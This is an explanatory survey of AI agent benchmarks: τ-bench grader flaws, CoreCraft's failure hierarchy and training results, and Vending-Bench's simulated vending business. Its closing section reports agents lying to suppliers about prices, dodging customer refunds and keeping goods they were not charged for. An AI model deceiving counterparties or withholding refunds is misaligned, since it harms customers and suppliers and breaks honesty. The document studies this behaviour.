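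Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, from September 2026, asks a model to build a customer-service agent from a company's records and from conversations with a simulated client. The best model working alone, Claude Opus 5, produced an agent that passed 23.9% of the test tasks. Working with an experienced engineer, the same class of model reached 82.2%. The models asked the client at most four questions on tasks where only the client knew 20 to 25 of the requirements. The agent at TheAgentCompany that ignored a colleague's advice made a similar mistake. One sentence of advice about the agent's design raised a telecom score from 31% to 67%, so the model could build a much better agent than it did unprompted.

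### Which parts are saturated

The telecom tasks went from hard to saturated in about a year. The top scores on *𝜏²-Bench Telecom*, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests new models, are 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8%. One task out of 114 is worth 0.9 points, so the three models are less than a task apart. Two of them, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, are small models, so the test no longer separates small models from frontier ones. The top score on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* is 91.9%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* marks the whole second version as saturated.

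Models still have room to improve on banking tasks. The best scores in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* are 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. All three exceed the 40% that agents scored at launch when given the documents, so that earlier score reflected the limits of the models at the time, not of the tasks. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced telecom with banking in its overall index of model ability to separate the best models more clearly. By September, it had replaced banking with a test of work across several business programs, so its banking ranking may lack some of the newest models.

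### Credit for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested the original τ-bench grader with an agent that did no work. The agent ended every conversation at once, yet passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In tasks like Ivan's, the correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. If the grader also requires no particular text, silence passes as well as a well-reasoned refusal. A second agent, which output all the data it had, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because its messages also happened to contain some of the required text.

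The do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, above GPT-4o's original score of about 35%. Its pass^8 is also 38%, because it does the same thing in every trial. The refusal tasks are still useful, because an agent that gives in to the customer and makes a forbidden change will fail them, but they make moderate scores hard to interpret. The Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* lists a score of 56% for o4-mini, which is 28 tasks out of 50. The do-nothing agent passed 19, so as few as nine of o4-mini's successes may have required any action. The telecom tasks mostly avoid this problem, because the phone stays broken until somebody repairs it.

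### Wrong answers in the answer key

Faulty tasks, like those that Kirgis and colleagues found in the airline domain, can also make a score too low. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) reviewed both original domains and estimated that faulty tasks limited scores to about 70% in airline and 92% in retail. In one airline task, the expected answer was to give a passenger a $150 certificate for a delay. The policy allows this only if the passenger changes or cancels the booking, which this passenger did not want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

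Other tasks had several good answers, but the grader accepted only one. In one task, a customer wanted to book a flight whose fare included free checked bags. The policy allowed a booking with no bags or with three free ones, but only the booking with no bags matched the expected database. The simulated customer's instructions were also incomplete in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer with two credit cards might ask to pay with "the credit card". A good agent would ask which one, but the customer's instructions did not contain the answer, and the grader accepted only one card.

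Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions, with three runs each.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 scored lowest of the three models, but the scores were too close to rank them. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 leads Qwen3-Thinking by 20 points. Some of the increase in scores comes from clearer instructions, which make the tasks easier as well as fairer, but that alone would not explain why GPT-5 gained so much more than Qwen3-Thinking.

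Even the corrected scores depend on the harness. Cuadron and colleagues built one that reminds the agent of the main rules before it changes the database and asks the customer to confirm the change. With this harness, Qwen3-Thinking's score on the corrected airline tasks rose to 78.2%, Claude Sonnet 4's to 80.3% and GPT-5's to 82.0%. Most of the difference between the models disappeared, which suggests that Qwen3-Thinking's extra failures were largely lapses that a reminder or a second check could prevent. However, the confirmation step also helps the agent, since a customer who knows what they want can catch its mistakes.

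The Princeton group removed 24 of the 50 tasks to make *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The resulting test is fairer, but so small that a single run scoring near 50% has a standard error of about 10 points. Sierra repaired the tasks instead, and credits Amazon's audit and contributions from Anthropic for many of the changes in the third version. Future AGI, a software vendor, reports more than 75 fixes and notes that the original 2024 tasks remain online uncorrected. The banking tasks have also needed repairs. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a corrected version and reported slightly higher scores across the tests it had updated. Scores labelled "τ-bench" are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version.

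According to Cuadron and colleagues, the second version kept the faulty retail tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% on that version, just below the estimated ceiling of 92%, so the missing eight points are poor evidence that the model lacks any ability. A score of 97% there would be suspicious, because the agent would have to match some of the wrong answers in the answer key, perhaps by breaking the policy or by having seen the key in training.

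## CoreCraft: sorting failures at a simulated retailer by the missing skill

CoreCraft is a simulated online shop for computer parts, where an agent works in customer support. Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI developers, built it to train and test models. Surge's researchers read the failed runs, judged which ability the agent had lacked in each, and arranged those abilities in five levels, from basic tool use to common sense. τ-bench, by contrast, records only whether an agent handled a request correctly.

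### A shop built around its tasks

The shop's database holds more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, products, support tickets, warranty terms and help articles. The agent works with them through 23 tools, including one that searches orders and one that checks whether parts are compatible. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) call the design task-centric in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, meaning that every record and tool is there to support varied and difficult tasks rather than just to make the shop bigger.

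People with customer support experience wrote the tasks. In an easy one, the agent must count the refunds the shop gave in July 2025. In a harder one, a customer's order has triggered a compatibility warning, and the agent must find out which of the processor, motherboard and memory caused it and suggest the cheapest fix. In the benchmark runs, the agent receives a single request and can take up to 1,000 steps before answering.

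A language model checks the answer against an expert's rubric. One criterion might require the answer to identify the power supply as too weak for the graphics card. Mehta and colleagues argue that such concrete criteria leave the grader little room for error, but they don't report how often the model agrees with human graders.

Because of the task-centric rule, CoreCraft tests the limits of what agents can do, so an agent's score does not measure the share of a real support desk's tickets that the agent could handle.

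### Ten search results and no warning

Much of the difficulty comes from untidy data. The order search tool returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders for a product. It got exactly ten, the oldest from 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

Surge AI describes another task in which an employee wants to know which of four motherboards has sold best in the last two months. GPT-5.2 searched for each one and got ten results every time. This time it noticed the limit, but it decided an exact count was impossible and suggested asking a colleague for a report. Claude Opus 4.6 got round the limit by searching by date. Its first results for one motherboard went back to 9 November, so it searched for earlier orders and got ten more, back to 20 October. A search before that date returned one last order.

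A normal shop website would probably show that there was a second page of results, so the missing warning could count as a fault in the tool. But Claude completed the task, so it is solvable, and GPT-5.2 had information about the limit. GPT-5.2 may have stopped too soon rather than lacked the ability to get round the limit, since the older GPT-5 avoided it in Surge AI's earlier tests by searching a month's orders one day at a time.

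Missing data can cause more harm. An employee asked whether a customer's faulty computer was still under warranty and could be returned. The order record was marked "delivered" but had no date. Gemini 3 Flash apparently took the delivery date to be 5 November because the shipment's ID number contained the digits 251105, and it wrote that the 21-day return period had ended. The shipping records showed that the computer had arrived on 13 November, so the customer could still return it. GPT-5.2 noticed that the date was missing and looked it up.

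### Five levels of ability

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested a dozen models on 150 CoreCraft tasks and proposed the five levels. The table gives one failure for each level.

| Level | Ability | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Choosing a tool and filling in its fields correctly | GPT-4o needed high-priority tickets but entered "high" in the status field, although there was a priority field |
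| 2. Planning | Breaking a task into steps that work in order | Nova 1 Pro needed the buyers of a recalled motherboard but typed the product's name into the ID field, without looking up the ID first |
| 3. Adaptability | Changing the approach when a step fails | Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spells "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop did not stock the customer's graphics cards |
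| 4. Groundedness | Keeping to the facts at hand | Kimi K2 Turbo's prompt gave the date as September 2025, but it searched for orders from August 2024 and presented them as orders from 2025 |
| 5. Common-sense reasoning | Inferring what a request or message implies | GPT-5 did not classify a ticket as a return, although the customer wanted a refund for a package that had arrived |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got no results for "Vortex Labs", but found the cards by searching for the product names. According to Ritchie and colleagues, weak models fail mostly at the first two levels, middling models at various levels, and the strongest mostly at the last two.

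### Do the failures really cluster?

The evidence for this pattern is thin. Expert evaluators at Surge AI assigned the failed runs to categories, but Ritchie and colleagues do not report whether two evaluators would give the same run the same label, or how many failures fell at each level, which they leave to future work. They also acknowledge that the levels overlap, and Surge called the hierarchy "only a first approximation" when first publishing it in November 2025.

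Some of the examples would fit another level just as well. Nova 1 Pro typed a product's name into the product ID field and "gold", a loyalty tier, into a customer ID field. These are much the same mistake, but Ritchie and colleagues classify the first as a failure of planning and the second as a failure of tool use. The "Vortex Labs" failure could be a lack of common sense, since a customer who names two particular cards has probably seen them in the shop.

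Other examples may not show a missing ability. The customer who wanted a refund explained that a child had used the card without permission, which a support worker might reasonably treat as a payment dispute. In another common-sense task, a customer asks about graphics cards and adds, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name on the account. The customer was apparently giving a name so that the agent could look up the right prices, but the error is partly due to the sentence's strange wording.

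The order of the levels may also partly reflect the order of events in a run. As Ritchie and colleagues note, an agent that cannot search the database never reaches the point where a subtle inference matters. Its failures will all appear at the bottom of the hierarchy, even if it also lacks common sense.

Later failures by strong models don't fit the pattern well. The search tool for CoreCraft's help articles finds only exact strings of text, as its description explains. Surge AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried six phrases, such as "cooling fan not starting", and found nothing. The word "fan" alone would have found the article. GPT-5.2 made nine failed searches about a monitor without trying the word "monitor" by itself. Both models kept using an approach that had stopped working, which is a failure of adaptability, the level that strong models had supposedly mastered. Mehta and colleagues,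 four of whom also worked on the hierarchy, classify such failures differently, under search strategy, persistence and exploration of the available tools.

Rerunning a task with one detail changed would test the hierarchy better than labelling finished runs. If Gemini 2.5 Pro passes the graphics-card task once the database spells the brand as the customer does, the rest of its plan was sound and the unexpected empty result caused the failure. Until somebody does this on many tasks, the hierarchy is a useful checklist of what can go wrong, but it doesn't establish that agents acquire these abilities in a fixed order.

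### Requirements that nobody states

Common sense is the vaguest of the five levels. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests something close to it with 205 scenarios in which an agent operates an iPhone simulated by a language model, and the user's request leaves out something important. The scenarios cover unstated goals, irreversible damage, privacy and accessibility.

In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Connecting the AirPods is easy, but the phone's volume balance is set far to the right and it is playing in stereo, so each person would hear only one channel. The agent has to find these settings, switch to mono and centre the balance. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent must also resume playback. One agent did all this in eight steps.

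The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios, compared with 39.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18.5% for GPT-4.1. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it completely. This is a sensible way to build a test, because it removes tasks that are too easy and shows that the rest are possible. But it also means we can infer little from the 48.3% figure about how often an agent would misjudge an ordinary request.

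The results support the claim that models of that generation often missed what a request implied, but often this was because they hadn't looked for the relevant information. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs that met some criteria but not all. In one of three common patterns, agents acted without checking the settings or the calendar. An agent that never opens the audio settings will fail the AirPods task no matter how good its common sense is. In the other two patterns, agents enabled a feature without the settings it depends on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary.

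The rubric can miss unstated requirements too. The balance control is an accessibility setting, and a user who hears poorly in one ear may have moved it on purpose. A considerate assistant might ask before changing the setting or restore it afterwards, but agents cannot ask questions in this test, and the rubric gives no credit for restoring it.

### One model, four scores

GPT-5.2 passed about 60% of the tasks in Ritchie and colleagues' January 2026 paper. In February, Mehta and colleagues reported a pass rate of only 29.7%, though the model had not become worse. The table adds another score from the February paper and one from Surge AI's *Leaderboards* as of April.

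| Tasks | Reasoning effort | Requirement for a pass | GPT-5.2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tasks in the January paper | High | Correct answer or action, judged with a rubric | 61% |
| 150 tasks kept out of training, February paper | Not stated | Every criterion | 24.8% |
| Main benchmark, February paper | High | Every criterion | 29.7% |
| Main benchmark, Surge's ranking | Extra high | Every criterion | 42.6% |

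The tasks changed between the papers because Surge kept adding new ones, and the scoring may have changed too. Mehta and colleagues count a task as passed only if the answer meets every criterion in the rubric, whereas Ritchie and colleagues do not state such a rule.

When an agent must meet every criterion to pass a task, a small difference in how often it meets each one can make a large difference in how many tasks it passes. Suppose each task has ten criteria and an agent meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will pass 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the tasks. If it meets each criterion 89% of the time, it will pass about 31%, roughly half as many.

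One wrong lookup can spoil several parts of an answer, so mistakes in real runs tend to occur together. Requiring an agent to meet every criterion therefore lowers its pass rate less than it would if mistakes were independent. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario and passed 48.3% of scenarios. If each scenario had four criteria, a typical number for that test, and they were independent, it would have passed 28%.

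The strict rule makes sense for customer support, since an email with the right product and the wrong price is still a bad email, but it makes scores harder to interpret. A pass rate of 30% could mean that an agent does most tasks badly, or that it gets just one detail wrong in most of them. Neither CoreCraft paper scores the same answers under both rules, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 61% and 29.7% comes from harder tasks and how much from stricter scoring.

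The order of the models also changed. GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5 by 61% to 57% in January, but lost by 24.8% to 30.5% on the tasks kept out of training. With 150 tasks in each set, both differences are small enough to be chance. More reasoning effort made a larger difference, raising GPT-5.2's score on the main benchmark by 13 points, so the model was capable of many of the tasks it failed at the lower setting.

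### Training a model in the shop

CoreCraft can also be used to train models. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model, on 1,000 of the shop's tasks and kept another 150 for testing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely.

The model attempted each task 16 times. A language model graded every attempt, and the reward was the share of criteria met, so an attempt that met six out of eight received 0.75. The training method, GRPO, compares the attempts at each task and adjusts the model towards those with above-average rewards. If all 16 attempts receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task. Partial credit helps because attempts that all fail the strict test can still receive different rewards.

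After one pass through the training tasks, the model did better on the 150 reserved tasks and on tests from outside Surge.

| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, reserved tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% | 11.4 |
| BFCL Parallel (making several tool calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |

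The gain on CoreCraft is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. But the reserved tasks use the same shop, tools and ten-result limit as the training tasks, and the model may have learned the quirks of that setup. The outside tests are better evidence of general improvement, but the retail part of τ²-bench is less convincing than the others. It also tests customer support for a shop, and with about 115 tasks, a gain of 7.4 points could be chance if the researchers ran the test only once.

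The Toolathlon result is the most persuasive, because the benchmark's 108 tasks include things like grading students' assignments and managing cloud servers, which have little to do with computer parts, and because Toolathlon's own evaluation service scored the trained model. After training, the model solved 38 tasks at least once in three runs, up from 32, and solved 19 every time, up from 10. Much of the improvement therefore came from doing reliably what the model could already do sometimes. It also averaged 33 turns per task, up from 28, which may mean that it explored and checked more. If so, some of the failures that Surge describes as capability gaps may be bad habits that fairly short training can correct.

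Mehta and colleagues credit the transfer to the quality, diversity and realism of CoreCraft. Their experiment can't show that, because they did not train the same model in a cruder environment for comparison, which they list as future work. Practice with tools of any kind might have helped as much. Surge AI's *Blog* reports similar gains for another model, Qwen3.5, after training on the company's environments in May 2026. The model gained 9.6 points on Toolathlon and 5.3 on τ²-bench, so the effect is at least not limited to GLM 4.6.

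### A test that is also a product

Surge has a commercial interest in these findings. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, name it among the companies that sell training environments. They report that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, so a set of 1,000 like the one used to train GLM 4.6 might cost $200,000 to $2 million. An employee of one start-up estimated that there are 10 to 20 times as many requests for training environments as for benchmarks.

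Surge sells training environments, so it benefits when leading models do badly on its test, especially if the failures look fixable. Mehta and colleagues describe the weaknesses they found as exactly the kind that training with detailed rubrics can improve. Surge's incentive doesn't justify dismissing the results, since other groups designed the outside tests, but it is a reason to want independent researchers to repeat the work and to be wary of examples that Surge chose without saying how common they were.

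The same range of difficulty does suit both the commercial and scientific aims, because tasks that always have the same result are of little use for either. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it in about 70% of attempts.

After an agent has trained in CoreCraft, its score there may reflect general skill or familiarity with this one shop. It may have learned that a search returning ten results has probably left some out, which would help it in any company, or that this shop writes "VortexLabs" as one word. A tester could find out which by raising the search limit to 25, respelling the brand names and running the agent again.

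This matters more now that scores are high. On Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads CoreCraft with 80.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Neon with 77.4% each. The best score in February 2026 was 42.6%. Nearly all the scores from both dates match a whole number of tasks out of 195, so the set has probably stayed the same size. The leader is only six tasks ahead of the next two models, a gap that chance could explain. Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell how much further scores could rise.

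The ranking doesn't show which models, if any, have trained on CoreCraft or something similar. Inkling 2 Small scores 71.8% on CoreCraft, just above Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 70.8%. But it falls far behind Sonnet on DAYJOB, Surge's newer and harder family of professional tests, with 13.8% against 40.5% in finance and 1.7% against 26.8% in law. Training on similar environments could explain this pattern, or it could simply be that customer support has become easy enough for a small model to do well.

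Surge still counts CoreCraft towards its overall index of professional ability, but it has built harder tests for leading models. One of these, HANDBOOK.md, requires agents to follow company handbooks of up to 124 pages. No leading model scored above 25% on it in June 2026, but by November the best score was 52.3%.

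## Vending-Bench: running one small business for a simulated year

A CoreCraft task ends when the agent answers one request, so a mistake in one task cannot damage the next. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for months, and a bad order or a misread email can affect everything that follows. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in business settings, built the benchmark. The company's founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), wanted to measure long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly towards a goal for a long time. They chose a business in which each job is easy, so if an agent can order drinks and set prices in the first week but not in the fifteenth, the difficulty of those jobs is unlikely to be the reason.

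### A machine with twelve slots

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine, which has six slots for small items and six for large ones. It searches the web for popular products and wholesalers, then orders by email, stating the products, the quantities, the delivery address and the account to charge. The goods reach its storage space a few days later. The agent can't operate the machine directly, so it instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to move the stock, set the prices and collect the cash.

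GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies. If the agent emails a real wholesaler's address, the environment looks up the company on the web and generates a reply from what it finds and what the agent asked for.

Each tool call advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, or roughly 20,000 words. It loses access to older material unless the agent has saved it in one of three kinds of notes. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time.

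### One day's sales

No language model plays the customers. GPT-4o only supplies three numbers for each product: a reference price, the base sales per day, and the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. The environment keeps these numbers fixed and calculates each day's sales from them. Backlund and Petersson describe the effect of price in words, and the simplest formula that fits is

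price factor = 1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price.

Suppose a can of cola has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of eight cans a day and an elasticity of −1.5, and the agent charges $2.50. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Step | Multiplier | Cans |
|---|---|---|
| Base sales | | 8.0 |
| Price 25% above the reference price | 1 − 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 | 5.0 |
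| Saturday | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| June | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Sunny weather | 1.15 | 7.6 |
| Slightly too many different products in the machine | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Random variation, then rounding | | 7 |

The machine sells seven cans if it holds at least seven. If each can cost the agent $1.00, the day's profit on cola is $10.50. At the reference price of $2.00, the machine would have sold about 11 cans for a profit of about $11, so the higher price did not increase profit. The purchase price matters much more. If the agent had paid $1.40 a can and charged $2.00, the profit on the same 11 cans would have been only $6.60.

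The agent sees none of these numbers. Each morning it learns what the machine sold, and it has to work out the rest by trying different products and prices. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the average daily sales of its products and discovered that weekends were busier.

### The first results

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored it by its final net worth. They counted cash, including any still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. One person with no knowledge of the simulation also played it once, for five hours, with the same tools. The table shows some of the results, which date from February 2025.

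| Agent | Average net worth | Worst run | Average items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run. It increased its net worth in three of its five runs, and o3-mini did so in four. The human played only once, so it is unknown how much human scores vary, but the player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt no matter how many times they repeated the game.

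The human is also a weak baseline because the runs covered different lengths of time. In five hours the human got through 67 simulated days and was still making sales at the end, while o3-mini reached day 222 in its longest run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained roughly $17 for each day it stayed in business, compared with $5 for the human and slightly less for o3-mini. The extra days therefore explain o3-mini's lead over the human, but not Sonnet's lead on average.

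Net worth also overstated how well some runs went. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one finished with more than $500 in cash. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. As a result, much of its net worth was unsold stock.

As in τ-bench, an agent that did nothing would have scored surprisingly well. Simulated time advances only when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that never used one would apparently have paid no fees and kept its $500, placing it above four of the nine models.

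### A late delivery and a message to the FBI

Many of the worst runs went wrong in the same way. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and that morning the agent told its helper to fill the machine. But the goods often arrived later in the day, so the helper reported that they were not in storage. The agents often concluded that something had gone badly wrong and tried to solve a problem that did not exist, where a person would have checked again in the afternoon or waited for the email confirming the delivery.

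In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent also misread the rules. It assumed the simulation would end after ten days without sales, but the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. It looked for a support team, announced that the business had closed, and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. When the harness sent its fixed message telling an idle agent to continue its mission, Sonnet answered that the business was dead. It did no useful work for the remaining 700 or so messages.

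Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before a delivery arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It wrote to the supplier every day with shorter and shorter deadlines, until it demanded $30,926.50 within one second. In its worst run, o3-mini also mistook goods in transit for delivered ones. Later it began typing tool names as ordinary text instead of calling the tools, and it was stuck doing this for about 1,300 messages.

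Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run. After more than 800 messages of despair and storytelling, it reread an old email, inferred from the date that the goods had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine, and started selling them.

The delivery emails were a little misleading, as many real couriers' emails are, but the mistake caused a delay of at most a day. These models could not recover from a small error. The harness may have made recovery harder, since after a few hundred messages the history visible to the model consisted largely of its own declarations that the business had failed. A harness that deleted those messages, or suggested looking in the storage room, might have rescued some runs. Backlund and Petersson report no such experiment, so the failures are clearer evidence of a weakness in these agents, meaning the models together with their harness, than in the models alone.

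### Had the memory filled up?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that the growing record of earlier events the models had to handle could not be the only cause of the late failures. If models broke down because their 30,000-token memory filled up, those whose memory filled later should have kept selling for longer. But across the nine models, the correlation between the average day on which memory filled and the average day on which sales stopped was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

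That figure is fragile because it rests on only nine pairs of averages, and one pair is very unusual. On average, Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days but did not fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even that correlation would not prove that full memory causes failure, because giving up early or using few tools can affect both dates.

The timing is better evidence that a growing input isn't the whole problem. If it were, performance should have fallen while the input was still growing, but Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory had filled. Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled.

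The comparison of dates doesn't rule out forgetting as a cause. Once the memory is full, each new message pushes out an old one, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point. An agent could have lost a supplier's address or the lesson of an earlier delivery. But forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the delivery mistake, because in individual runs agents often made it within days of placing an order.

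In another experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse as its memory increased from 10,000 to 30,000 to 60,000 tokens. Longer input may therefore have contributed after all, although five runs per setting is a small sample when results vary this much. The agents also made poor use of their notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never read it back, while the human used the same notepad to look up suppliers' addresses and account numbers.

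Unexpectedly, removing the daily fee did not increase GPT-4o mini's sales. The model tended to let the days pass without doing anything. With a $5 daily fee, every run ended before day 100.

### A full year with less honest suppliers

Andon Labs has since replaced this version with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which every agent gets a full simulated year unless it goes bankrupt. An agent's score is the money in its bank account at the end, and unsold stock doesn't count. An agent that does nothing now runs out of money, because the year's fees come to $730.

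The business is also harder to run in the new environment. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after attracting the agent with a better offer, and even honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, a reliable supplier may go out of business, and customers write to demand refunds. Andon Labs based these problems on its experience with real vending machines. It also gave the agents better note-taking tools and a reminder system, so that failures would be less likely to result from poor tools. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

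In the newest scores, from November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-6 Astra had led in September with $15,515. The table also includes a selection of other models. Andon Labs published their scores in September, except for Claude Fable 5.2's, which is from November.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
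| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

These scores are averages of five or six runs, and the runs differ a lot. Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra's score a margin of $1,074 either way, which is more than the gap between it and Gemini 4 Carbon's. The margin for Claude Opus 5 is $2,094, so the drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could also be due to chance.

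According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy their goods cheaply, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. The steady tool use is the coherence that Backlund and Petersson set out to measure, and its absence ruined many runs in early 2025. Among models that stay in business all year, purchase prices probably explain more of the difference in scores, so a low score today may reflect weak bargaining more than a lack of coherence.

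Claude Fable 5.2, for example, finished twelfth. According to Andon Labs, as reported by 新智元, it paid 40% more than others for the same goods. In the cola example, paying $1.40 a can instead of $1.00 cuts the day's profit by 40%. The model also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and kept poor track of earlier events. It had recognised the simulation and remembered details of the paper describing it, which made it suspicious of suppliers and customers. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution.

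### How much money was there to make?

A score in dollars has no natural maximum, so it is hard to know how much models could still improve. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, and Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about 26% of that. Epoch AI repeats the estimate and adds that the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 rather than measuring it from a skilled human's run, and the only human result in the original paper is the single run of 67 simulated days. At that person's pace, a full simulated year would take about 27 hours.

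To end the year with the estimated $63,000, an agent must make about $173 a day before the daily fee, compared with about $43 for GPT-6 Astra. If every item brought in $1.25 more than it cost, the machine would have to sell nearly 140 items a day, or more than 11 from each of its 12 slots. Larger margins would reduce that number, but the agent would have to find products that customers will pay more for or suppliers who agree to very low prices.

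It also leaves little time for learning. An agent with $500 can't fill the machine with expensive goods on the first day. It also has to learn by trial and error which products sell, while anyone who calculates the best strategy from the simulation's demand figures already knows this. Each week the agent spends learning at $43 a day would leave it about $900 behind the $173 daily average, and it would have to make up that shortfall later.

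The $63,000 is therefore useful as a sign that the models could earn far more in the simulation, but much less useful as a human baseline. Several people would each have to play a full simulated year with the same tools to show whether GPT-6 Astra is worse than a competent shopkeeper or already better than most.

### Competing at one location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and make agreements, but each gets its own score. A price that works well when an agent has the only machine may lose customers when a competitor nearby charges less.

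Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three models alone and in four games against one another.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. All three models earned less than they did alone, but Opus 5.5 earned only 12% less, while the other two earned about a quarter less. With only four games, that difference may not mean much.

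An Arena score depends on the opponents as well as the agent. If every rival improves, a model may earn less than it did before without having become worse, so scores from games with different participants are not comparable. The Arena is better suited to studying how agents treat competitors, and Andon Labs reported many findings about this.

### False quotes, refused refunds and price cartels

Many of the agents lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its existing supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 told a supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45 for a product, when the real price was $2.55.

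Models also recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. This rule may miss some lies by models that reveal little of their reasoning.

Some models also avoided paying refunds to customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports Andon Labs' finding that Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. Claude Opus 4.6 had behaved similarly in solo runs. In its review of the year, quoted by Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and said that it had saved hundreds of dollars. GPT-6 Sol saved money in other ways, keeping goods that suppliers had never charged it for and selling stock that it had promised to withdraw.

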